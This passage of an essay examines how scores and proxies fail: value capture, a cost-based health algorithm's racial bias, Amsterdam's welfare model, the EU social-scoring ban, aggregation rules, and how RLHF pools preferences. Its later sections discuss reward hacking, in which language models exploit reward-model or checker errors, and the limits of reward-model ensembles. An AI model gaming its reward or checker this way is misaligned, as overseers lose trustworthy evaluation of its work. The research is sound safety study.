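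The remaining gap comes from the weights, because somebody has to choose them. Suppose one resident does 30 hours of paid work and 5 hours of volunteering a week, and another does 10 and 25. If an hour of volunteering counts for half an hour of paid work, the first resident leads 32.5 to 22.5. If it counts for an hour and a half, the second leads 47.5 to 37.5. More data can't settle which of them contributes more. Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that disagreements over mathematical definitions of fairness are disagreements about values, and that putting them into mathematics makes them harder to follow for the people they affect most.

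The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave a more general reason to separate welfare from output. In his lecture *Equality of What?* (1979), he argued that a just society should pay attention to people's capabilities, the things they are able to do and be, such as moving about, eating well and taking part in their community. The same income gives different people different capabilities. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need much more money than a neighbour to get around the same town.

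Output is an even worse measure of capabilities than income is. A person may produce something without being paid for it, and may be unable to turn what income they have into a decent life. Sen's argument also rules out using reported satisfaction instead of contribution. As he stressed in later work, people who have been deprived for a long time often learn to expect little and may say they are content.

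### Value capture

A score can also change what people want. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided to put steps first.

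Value capture happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that presents a simpler version of them, usually a number, and the simpler version takes over their reasoning. Nguyen thinks people are vulnerable to this because a clear number has an advantage both in private thought and in public argument. They then stop adjusting their values to their own experience and, in his comparison with clothes, buy them "off the rack". His more recent wording, quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), also covers people whose values are still developing, which would include any child who grew up with a contribution score.

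Value capture differs from gaming in that the person wants the score itself. The contractors in Texarkana who taught children the test answers were gaming, because they wanted the score for the money it brought them. A resident whose values have been captured might once have visited an old neighbour for his company, and now visit whoever earns her the most points. An audit would find nothing wrong, because her records are honest.

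Whether she is worse off depends on what welfare is. If it means getting what one wants, a resident who wants a high score and has one is doing well. If it includes friendship whether or not she still values it, she has lost something, and a survey of her satisfaction might not detect the loss. Nguyen's story is also only an anecdote, and step counters may well help some people who want to walk more. He objects to people basing what they value on the number, so his objection wouldn't apply to someone who ignored the target for an evening at the opera.

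### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Research on American health care offers stronger evidence that choosing the wrong measure can do harm by itself. Large health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to decide who should get them. Because nobody can directly observe who would benefit most, the health systems assume it is the patients with the greatest needs, and many algorithms use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

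Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined one widely used algorithm of this kind. Outsiders can rarely study such systems properly, but these researchers had the algorithm's inputs and scores and the patients' later health records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital's programme automatically selected patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

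The researchers asked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions and used laboratory results and vital signs to assess how severe they were. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent.

Averages for the whole sample suggest how this happened. Black patients had 58 per cent more active illnesses than white patients (1.9 against 1.2), but their care cost only 12 per cent more. They made fewer outpatient visits and almost twice as many emergency visits. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that even when spending was equal, more of the care Black patients received was for crises, such as complications of diabetes. They had less access to care, so the health system spent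 less on them than on equally sick white patients, and the algorithm's scores counted lower spending as better health.

The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health. Cost looked like an effective proxy by some measures of accuracy, but a more accurate forecast of cost would have reproduced the unequal spending more precisely. Counting the patients selected would not have revealed the bias. Black patients might even have seemed to benefit from the algorithm, since they made up about 12 per cent of the yearly records and 17.7 per cent of those it picked for extra help.

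Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. According to a summary by NIHCM, an American health-policy foundation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on the borderline were equally healthy. They tested algorithms with other targets separately. The 46.5 per cent figure therefore shows how large the disparity was, but not what a particular new algorithm would do, such as one that predicts illness instead of cost.

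The study covers one hospital and one algorithm, and the cost of people's medical care is not the same as their contribution. But both depend on how institutions have treated them. Someone employers have repeatedly turned down will have a short record of paid work, however much they could have done.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare algorithm

Careful designers might avoid such mistakes. Amsterdam tried to with Smart Check, a system for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. An earlier Dutch algorithm had contributed to a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

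Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of Smart Check and data on its results. Their investigation, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), describes the city's safeguards. The city chose a type of model whose predictions are easy to interpret. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city consulted its data protection officer, an outside data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved.

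Comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, led the city to drop some variables. The council still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, saying the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

A low rate of fraud makes false accusations hard to avoid. Among 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent. A fairly good model might flag 24 of these, along with a tenth of the honest ones, or 97 people. Four out of five people flagged would then be innocent. Smart Check screened for major errors as well as fraud, so its actual share of wrong flags could have been lower. The record it had to improve on was also poor, since more than half of the city's existing investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

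The city wanted to spread wrongful investigations equally across groups. But the model had learned from 3,400 past investigations, which could have passed on the investigators' biases. The model did not use nationality or gender, but in the first test, in May 2022, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. After the team changed how much weight different groups had in the training data, the model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

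The city then tried Smart Check on live applications and found it neither fair nor effective, MIT Technology Review reported. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025), some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the project.

Smart Check estimated the risk of errors in applications, not anybody's contribution, so it is only indirect evidence about contribution scores. It does show that a well-funded team can follow most of the standard advice and still fail. Supporters of careful testing can also cite the case as support, because the tests found the biases and the city stopped the project. The Participation Council, however, had objected to the system's purpose before there were any results, and equal error rates would not have answered that objection. The model did not estimate what a delayed payment would do to the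 applicant.

### The European ban on social scoring

Critics who object to the use of a score, and not just to its formula, tend to favour legal limits. The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of social scoring in Article 5(1)(c). The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, set out three conditions. The ban applies only if all three hold:

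- Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system's purpose or use is to evaluate or classify people or groups over a certain period of time. It does so on the basis of their social behaviour, or of known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics.
- The resulting score leads, or could lead, to detrimental or unfavourable treatment of people or groups. This treatment must either take place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour or its gravity.

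Treatment is unfavourable if it is worse than what others get, even if it does no particular harm. The ban can cover rewards for high scorers, because everyone else is then treated worse. It binds companies as well as public bodies. It still applies when a human makes the final decision, if the AI system's score plays a sufficiently important part.

One of the Commission's examples closely resembles a contribution score. A municipality rates how trustworthy its residents are, then withdraws benefits from those with low ratings and watches them more closely. The rating takes into account insufficient volunteering, late library books and rubbish left out on the wrong day. The guidelines treat this as prohibited because the penalties are out of proportion to the behaviour.

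Much scoring remains lawful, provided it has a specific and legitimate purpose, uses relevant data, and leads only to justified and proportionate treatment. A bank can score borrowers on their income and expenses. A car insurer can charge more to a customer whose tracking device shows speeding, and an online shop can offer quicker refunds to customers who rarely return things. Under the guidelines, employee evaluations are not prohibited as such, so a company might lawfully use data about its staff's work to score their contribution.

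The ban concerns how people are treated because of a score, so it may also not cover the kind of optimisation that worries the theorists. Suppose a system chose bus routes and clinic hours to raise the city's average score, but never used individual scores to make decisions about the people who had them. It might escape the ban even if it made residents worse off. The ban would be more likely to apply if the system moved services away from low-scoring groups.

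People can also challenge scores under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives them a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that strengthen their position. In one, the court held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In the other, it held that people are entitled to meaningful information about how such a decision was made.

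A right to contest works best against factual errors. A resident could prove that she volunteered for six hours, not four, but that wouldn't show that volunteering is a bad measure of how well she lives. The right also does little to reassure people. A study of benefit recipients, described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and left their basic opposition unchanged.

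The ban on social scoring has applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules for enforcing it since 2 August 2025. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's annual global turnover (Pingen, 2025). When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the ban after the enforcement rules took effect, nobody had announced any action under it. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding and leave authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). Older laws have had clearer effects. A Dutch court ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a national risk-scoring system, was unlawful, and Poland gave up a system for profiling unemployed people after it was found unconstitutional.

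### The case for measuring people anyway

Without a score, officials still have to judge people, and they may do it badly. In 1984, an employee of a Dutch welfare office secretly watched his neighbour Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, and recorded visits from a male friend. The office cut her benefits based on his notes, and she had to go to court to get them back. Amsterdam tested its own caseworkers for bias as it had tested Smart Check, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the first model's bias. Few institutions run such a test on their staff before they introduce an algorithm.

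Measurement can also reveal people whom institutions neglect. Sen himself used population figures in 1990 to argue that more than 100 million women were missing, mostly in Asia, because families and health services had given girls and women less care than boys and men. Obermeyer and colleagues needed records of patients' illnesses to show that sick Black patients were losing out. Spotting a bad proxy like this may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a method on health-care claims and reports that a balanced sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased of three possible targets. The method works only if the data already include a better target, such as chronic illness.

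These examples weaken the case against measurement, but they offer little support for contribution scores. Sen's figures described whole populations and did not include scores for individual women. The hospital data described individuals, but they measured illness, which is much closer to the programme's purpose. A city could likewise survey its residents' health, housing and loneliness to find out whom it was failing, without ranking anyone by what they contribute.

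The critics disagree about what to do. Jacobs and Wallach want designers to state and test their assumptions, and to abandon a measure where using it compromises important values. The Participation Council wanted no algorithm at all. Amsterdam's experience doesn't show who is right, because the city found serious faults in both its model and its caseworkers.

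## The view that the fault lies in adding people together

Even if a city replaced its contribution score with an accurate measure of each resident's welfare, it would still have to combine thousands of numbers into one before a system could maximise anything. According to the fifth view, this step can do harm by itself, because the total can rise while some residents are ruined.

Unlike the other views, this one doesn't depend on a mismatch between the score and welfare, so its supporters have to argue about the goal. If the goal is the largest possible sum of welfare and the scores are accurate, a higher sum is an improvement by definition, no matter who is made worse off.

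### Whether a society is like one person

The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) against classical utilitarianism, the view that a society should maximise total welfare. A person may sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the same person suffers the pain and enjoys the health. Classical utilitarianism applies this reasoning to a whole society. But if one resident loses 5 points and another gains 6, the gain doesn't compensate the resident who lost. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

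Robert Nozick made a related objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the utility monster, an imaginary being that gains far more from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. If an apple gives other people 1 point of pleasure and the monster 100, maximising total pleasure means giving the monster every apple.

Nobody has met a being like Nozick's utility monster, but a score can make some people look like one. If contribution has a heavy tail, each unit of support may raise some residents' recorded output a hundred times as much as their neighbours'. A system that maximises total contribution will then treat those residents as utility monsters, even if the support hardly improves their lives.

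The economist John Harsanyi gave the best argument for summing in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that each person chooses between risky options as if maximising expected utility, and that society does the same. He also assumed that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. From these assumptions he proved that society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

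Rules that do not add utilities together can rank an option lower even when everyone affected prefers it. For example, a city can give two residents 4 points of utility each, or it can toss a coin and give one of them 10 and the other nothing. Each resident prefers the toss because it gives them an expected 5 points. The sum rule also ranks the toss higher, since its total is 10 rather than 8. A rule that judges each outcome by its worse-off resident ranks the toss lower, because that resident gets nothing instead of 4 points.

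Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle the matter. It allows unequal weights, and a city can't justify equal ones without some way to compare different people's welfare. Amartya Sen objected that utilities derived from choices between risks needn't measure how well off people are. In 1967, Peter Diamond questioned the theorem's assumption about society. If a clinic has one free place and two equally needy patients, a sum rule rates tossing a coin for the place the same as handing it to one of them, but many people think the coin is fairer.

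The theorem also does not support summing contribution scores. Its utilities describe what people prefer, and few people choose between risks to maximise the contributions a city records for them.

### Ten units for two people

Suppose a city has ten units of support to divide between two residents who both start at zero welfare. The first gains 1 point per unit and the second gains 0.8. The city could maximise the sum or product of their welfare, or the welfare of whoever is worse off.

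Another option is priority weighting, which gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. Derek Parfit discussed this view in *Equality or Priority?* (1991). One version adds up the square roots of people's welfare, so a small gain for someone at a welfare level of 1 counts twice as much as the same gain for someone at 4.

| Rule | Units to first | Units to second | First's welfare | Second's welfare | Total welfare |
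|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum of square roots | 5.56 | 4.44 | 5.56 | 3.56 | 9.11 |
| Product | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Minimum | 4.44 | 5.56 | 4.44 | 4.44 | 8.89 |

The sum rule gives the second resident nothing because each unit helps that resident a fifth less than it helps the first. The minimum rule lowers the total by 1.11 points and raises the second resident from 0 to 4.44.

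All four rules belong to one family, in which each rule maximises the sum of w^p/p, where w is a person's welfare and p depends on the rule. The sum rule has p = 1 and the square-root rule has p = ½. As p approaches 0, the division approaches that of the product rule, and as p falls without limit, it approaches that of the minimum rule. A lower p means giving up more of the total to help the worse off.

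How much total welfare these rules give up depends on how much each resident gains per unit. If the second resident gains only 0.01 points per unit, the minimum rule gives that resident 9.9 of the ten units and leaves both residents at about 0.1. The total is then 0.2, when it could have been 10. If instead the first resident gains 100 points per unit, like Nozick's utility monster, the square-root rule gives the second resident less than a tenth of a unit, so a mild priority for the worse off hardly protects them. The product rule still splits the units evenly.

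Defenders of the sum can reply that the example unfairly assumes every unit helps as much as the one before. If each resident's gain depended on the square root of the units received, the sum rule would divide the units 6.1 to 3.9. Food and money usually bring diminishing returns, so a system that maximises total welfare will often share them. Recorded output may behave differently, for instance if training makes a skilled worker better able to use more training.

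Writers often credit Rawls with the minimum rule, but his principle was about the worst-off group's share of goods such as income and opportunity, and he put basic liberties first. Nozick would have rejected all four rules, because he thought people have rights that no total can override.

### When people can leave the count

The choice of rule becomes harder when the population can change. Suppose ten residents have welfare scores of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20, with a mean of 11. If the three lowest scorers leave, the mean rises to 14, although nobody is better off. A system that maximises the average can therefore raise it by moving low scorers out, much as a school can raise its average mark by turning weak pupils away.

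A system that maximises the total has no such incentive here, since the departures lower the total from 110 to 98. But it will favour any change that adds enough people with positive scores. A thousand residents at 0.2 each total 200, so they rank above the original ten. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called the general result the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living has a higher total.

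The average rule also gives a strange result when people join. Adding one person in misery, at −10, to the original ten lowers the mean to 9.1. Adding ten people with decent lives, at 5 each, lowers it to 8, so the average rule ranks adding the person in misery as better. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion. One compromise is to subtract a threshold from each person's welfare before adding, but that can again give a reason to expel people. With a threshold of 5, the residents at 2 and 4 count as −3 and −1, so the total rises when they leave.

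A city can avoid much of this trouble by listing the residents before the system starts and counting everyone on the list afterwards, wherever they live. If the three lowest scorers leave and their welfare falls to 1 each, the system's score, which is the mean over the list, falls from 11 to 10.1.

This repair requires the city to keep measuring people who have moved away and to decide how to score those who have died. Newcomers and children born later count for nothing, so the system can take resources from them without lowering the score. The city could add them by making a new list every year, but then a resident who left in January would count for only one year, after which the average would be 14 again. A list of existing people also gives no guidance about policies that affect who will be born.

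### How AI training already combines people

Developers of language models already combine many people's preferences, often without deliberately choosing a rule for doing so. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every way of training on preferences amounts to a collective decision rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model usually pools many people's choices between pairs of answers.

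Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, found that a reward model trained in the usual way, with enough data on randomly chosen pairs, ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the others. In elections, the Borda count is a voting rule that adds up the ranks voters give each candidate.

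Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival with 60 per cent of the vote. But B beats C every time and beats A 40 per cent of the time, an average of 70 per cent, so B gets the highest reward. If the majority pretended to rank B last, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who give feedback have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

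Ranks also leave out how much people care. In the paper's main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and most of its customers come from high-income families. Those students would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families pay for college. Suppose 80 per cent of students lose 1 point from reading about the grants and the rest gain 20. Students gain 3.2 points on average, but four in five comparisons favour the answer that leaves the grants out, so training makes the chatbot mention them less.

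More data of the same kind can't always fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm using only comparisons can recover the ranking by average utility for every population. The Borda ranking matches that ranking under some conditions, such as when people's disagreements follow the same well-behaved random pattern for every answer.

The usual method, RLHF, can even favour people who care less. In the model that *The Sign Estimator* (2025) analyses, RLHF weights each user by the variance of their choices. Someone who is equally likely to pick either answer has a variance of 0.25. Someone who picks the same answer 95 per cent of the time has a variance of 0.0475, and so gets less than a fifth of the weight. Strong optimisation can make such errors worse. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that a small gap in reward between two answers can then greatly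 change how often the model gives each one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues see a benefit as well as a fault in this neglect of strong preferences. A system that gave strong preferences full weight would serve the low-income students better, but it could also cater to whoever had the most extreme preferences, which they think could be quite dangerous. Nozick's monster, for example, would fare worse under a Borda count than under a sum.

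They also tested what happens when a reward model learns from people who judge by different standards. Half of their data came from raters who chose the more helpful answer, and half from raters who chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer for 52.4 per cent of prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The figure was 3.7 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both.

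When the researchers instead trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the low end of that range, the figure fell to 13.4 per cent. The model's accuracy at recognising helpful answers was slightly lower, at 66.2 per cent instead of 68.2. Using the low end is a way of giving priority to the worst case, but the two sets of raters were following different instructions, so the result is weak evidence about people whose interests conflict.

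### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this kind of training can cost the average user. Each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every answer, and prefers answer a to answer b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b))))

Here β measures how reliably people choose the answer they prefer (it isn't the penalty in the earlier RLHF formula). A training method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the model it produces, in the worst possible population and with unlimited data.

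If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The bound is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. It gets worse as choices become more reliable, because a person who always picks the preferred answer reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it.

The proof uses a minority with a strong preference. Suppose β is 5 and 19.9 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from answer a and nothing from any other answer. The rest get nothing from a and 0.1 from every other answer. Every comparison then splits evenly. Answer a has an average utility of 0.199 and the others have 0.080, but the data don't distinguish a from the others, so a training method can do no better than chance at picking it.

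Without a limit on how far the model can move from the base model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this bound, or about 6.4 when β is 5. An alternative, Nash learning, achieves the bound itself. It looks for a random mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats on average in head-to-head comparisons.

RLHF can do far worse when it has to stay close to the base model. Suppose most users get welfare of 1 from answer c, 1/β from a and nothing from b, while a tiny minority gets 1 from b and nothing from the others. If nearly all the comparisons involve c, the reward model mostly learns how often a and b beat c. The majority almost always chooses c over either, so the minority's votes can give b a higher reward than a. The base model hardly ever gives answer c, and the trained model has to stay close to it, so training in effect chooses between a and b, and picks b. When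 β is 5, a minority of 3 per cent is enough to cause this, and a would have given users about 6.5 times as much welfare on average. When β is 10, one user in 5,000 is enough, and a would have given about 500 times as much.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, is more favourable to RLHF. It traces such exponential losses to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the base model gives. When these match, RLHF with clipped rewards has a distortion proportional to β, which no method can beat by more than a constant factor. A mismatch makes some loss unavoidable, but the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The earlier bound still holds, and it applies to every method.

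Asking each person more than once can get around that bound. In the earlier example, the 19.9 per cent minority would choose option a about 99 per cent of the time, and everyone else would choose it about 38 per cent of the time. Ten repeated comparisons would usually be enough to tell the two groups apart. Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that repetition can recover the ranking by average utility, and that halving the smallest gap between two options adds only a roughly constant number to the repeats needed per person.

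Methods that rely on a person's repeated answers assume that those answers are independent, which is doubtful if people remember what they said. Existing data also contain few repeats. In its January 2024 data, the comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using the time people take to choose as another sign of how strongly they feel.

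Other fixes change the voting rule instead. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) mentions reweighting the training data so that the reward model follows majority preferences. That would not help the students who need Pell Grants, because they are outvoted.

A system that raises average welfare can still make some groups worse off. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate comparisons, then trained systems to choose which coffee to serve. Two systems that treated everyone alike produced higher average welfare than random serving, but lower welfare for several groups defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. For the group that did worst, the best fixed mixture of coffees would have given 1.28 times as much welfare as Nash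 learning did. The same ratio for random serving was 1.12.

A system that knew which groups people belonged to and could serve them different coffees reduced the ratio to 1.08. Brodkey and colleagues had chosen some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average, and a bad cup of coffee is a small loss. Their remedy also requires giving different people different things, which a city can do with advice but not with a bus route.

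### Fairer rules and faulty scores

Every aggregation rule takes the individual scores as given, and choosing a different rule would not have helped anyone in the town with four attributes. All the residents there are alike and follow the same path, so the sum, average, product and minimum of their contribution scores all peak at the same point, where each resident's welfare has fallen from 16 to 14.1.

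A fairer rule can also make a bad score more harmful. Suppose the ten units in the earlier example are pressure to work, and the points measure contribution instead of welfare. The first resident is healthy and loses no welfare by working more. The second is ill and loses a point of welfare for each point of contribution. The sum rule puts all the pressure on the healthy resident. The minimum rule puts more than half of it on the ill one, who loses 4.4 points of welfare.

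The minimum rule is also especially sensitive to errors, whereas independent errors mostly cancel out in a sum. Among the thousand equally good residents whose top score averaged about 82, the lowest score would average about 18. A system that uses only the lowest score will help whoever has the largest downward error.

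## Whether adding more indicators makes a score safer

Designers who worry that a score leaves something out usually add more indicators. A city might begin with earnings and volunteering, then add school attendance, care for relatives and neighbours' ratings, expecting twenty indicators to be harder to exploit than two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives a reason to doubt that this makes the score safer, because it can apply even when only one attribute is omitted.

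The town with four attributes supports both sides. If the score counts k of the four attributes and the system maximises it, residents divide their whole budget equally among those k, and their welfare ends at 10√k. That is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. Residents start at 16, so they end up worse off if the score counts one or two attributes and better off if it counts three or four.

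But this assumes that more of one attribute can make up for less of another. Suppose instead that welfare were the product of the four attributes, so that a life with no rest or no care would be worth nothing. Welfare would start at 49 and could reach 625, but maximising a score that left out any attribute would reduce welfare to 0, whether the score counted one attribute or three.

### What averaging removes

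The statistical case for breadth is that errors partly cancel. Suppose a score is the average of k indicators, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two indicators have correlation r. The error variance of the average is

rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/k

Only the second term shrinks as k grows. If σ² is 1 and r is 0.3, ten indicators leave an error variance of 0.37, and adding more can't bring it below 0.3. The ten reduce error about as much as 2.7 independent indicators would. Majka and El-Mhamdi hope that combining proxies in this way might soften Goodhart's law, but they leave it to future work.

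Breadth can also make gaming harder. Suppose altering an indicator by m points takes a resident m²/2 units of effort. If the score has one indicator, raising it by a point takes 0.5 units. If the score averages ten indicators, the easiest way to raise it by a point is to alter all ten by a point each, which takes 5 units. Breadth doesn't give this protection if a single act can alter every indicator, such as bribing the clerk who enters the data. It didn't protect Colombia's poverty index, because whoever falsified a family's interview could change as many answers as necessary.

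### Errors that all the indicators share

The term rσ² comes from errors that the indicators share. For example, earnings, working hours and an employer's rating all leave out the care someone gives at home, and so would a hundred more indicators from employers.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses panels of AI judges that score a language model's answers, but its mathematics also applies to indicators. It proves that the scores alone cannot identify an error shared by all the judges. If ten indicators all rate a resident 10 points too high, the data look exactly as they would if the resident deserved those points. Disagreement between indicators reveals only the errors that averaging already reduces, so close agreement does not prove accuracy. Identifying a shared error requires outside evidence, such as interviews with the residents, or further assumptions.

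Afrin and Shihab also calculate how much a search can exploit the errors that remain. Suppose a system picks the best-scoring of K options, and the errors are normal with mean zero and variance v. On average, the winner's score will exceed its true value by at most √(2v ln K). Ten indicators with r = 0.3 have the same limit for a million options as one indicator has for 166. Adding indicators therefore gives a lot of protection, but a system can cancel it by searching more options. The limit doesn't hold for heavy-tailed errors. Averaging a fixed number of those makes extreme errors rarer, but the tail stays heavy.

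The calculation also treats r as fixed. People would estimate r from ordinary cases, while a powerful system searches for unusual ones. Any action that raises many indicators at once without helping anyone will do well in that search, so the errors may be much more alike among the options it picks. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models trained with an imperfect automatic checker. Training strengthens tricks that work on many questions and suppresses those that work on few.

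### Whether one indicator can make up for another

The formula for combining indicators matters, as does the number of indicators. An arithmetic mean adds k values and divides by k, while a geometric mean multiplies them and takes the k-th root.

| Income, education, health | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

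A system that maximises the arithmetic mean gains nothing by choosing the third resident's life over the first's. The geometric mean strongly rewards avoiding a zero, but it also gives people a strong incentive to falsify low values. Falsely recording health as 0.05 instead of 0 raises the geometric mean by 0.34 and the arithmetic mean by less than 0.02.

The United Nations Development Programme made this change to its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income for each country. In 2010 it replaced the arithmetic mean it had used since 1990 with a geometric mean, so that success in one area could no longer fully offset failure in another. The economist Martin Ravallion objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010) that the new formula implied a much lower monetary value for an extra year of life in poor countries than in rich ones.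 When a country's income is near the bottom of the scale, a tiny rise in income can improve the index as much as a large rise in life expectancy.

Neither formula protects anything outside the index. A geometric mean still rises when any of its indicators rises, so the theorem about omitted attributes applies to it too.

### Panels of reward models

AI developers have tried using more indicators by replacing a single reward model with an ensemble of several. They hope to prevent reward hacking, in which a language model earns high rewards by exploiting errors in the reward model.

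Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. They used the five models' scores to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and used a much larger reward model to represent people's true preferences. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, choosing by the average score still led to overoptimisation. Choosing by the lowest score, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement, avoided it. When they instead used the scores to train a model, these two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only with a small added penalty for moving away from the base model. A fifth reward model usually added little to the first four.

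Results with human preference data were less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared two kinds of panel, each made up of five reward models. Members of one kind started from the same pretrained model, while those of the other had each gone through separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The researchers used a single reward model or a panel to choose the best of several summaries of online posts, then had a larger reward model compare the chosen summaries with the original system's. The chosen summary won 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with a panel that shared its pretraining, and 90 per cent with a panel that didn't.

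Even the more diverse panels had shared weaknesses. After training for helpfulness, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data. Training on summaries doubled their length, and training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers. All the panel's members rewarded these habits, so averaging their scores didn't help. Taking the lowest score can't help either when every member makes the same mistake.

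Later work has mostly tried to make panels need less computation or to make them more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs whose members share most of their network, and research that stresses diverse reward signals. Eisenstein and colleagues found that members with more in common made more similar errors, so these two aims can conflict. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that panels can't eliminate reward hacking without extra information about unfamiliar answers.

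Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

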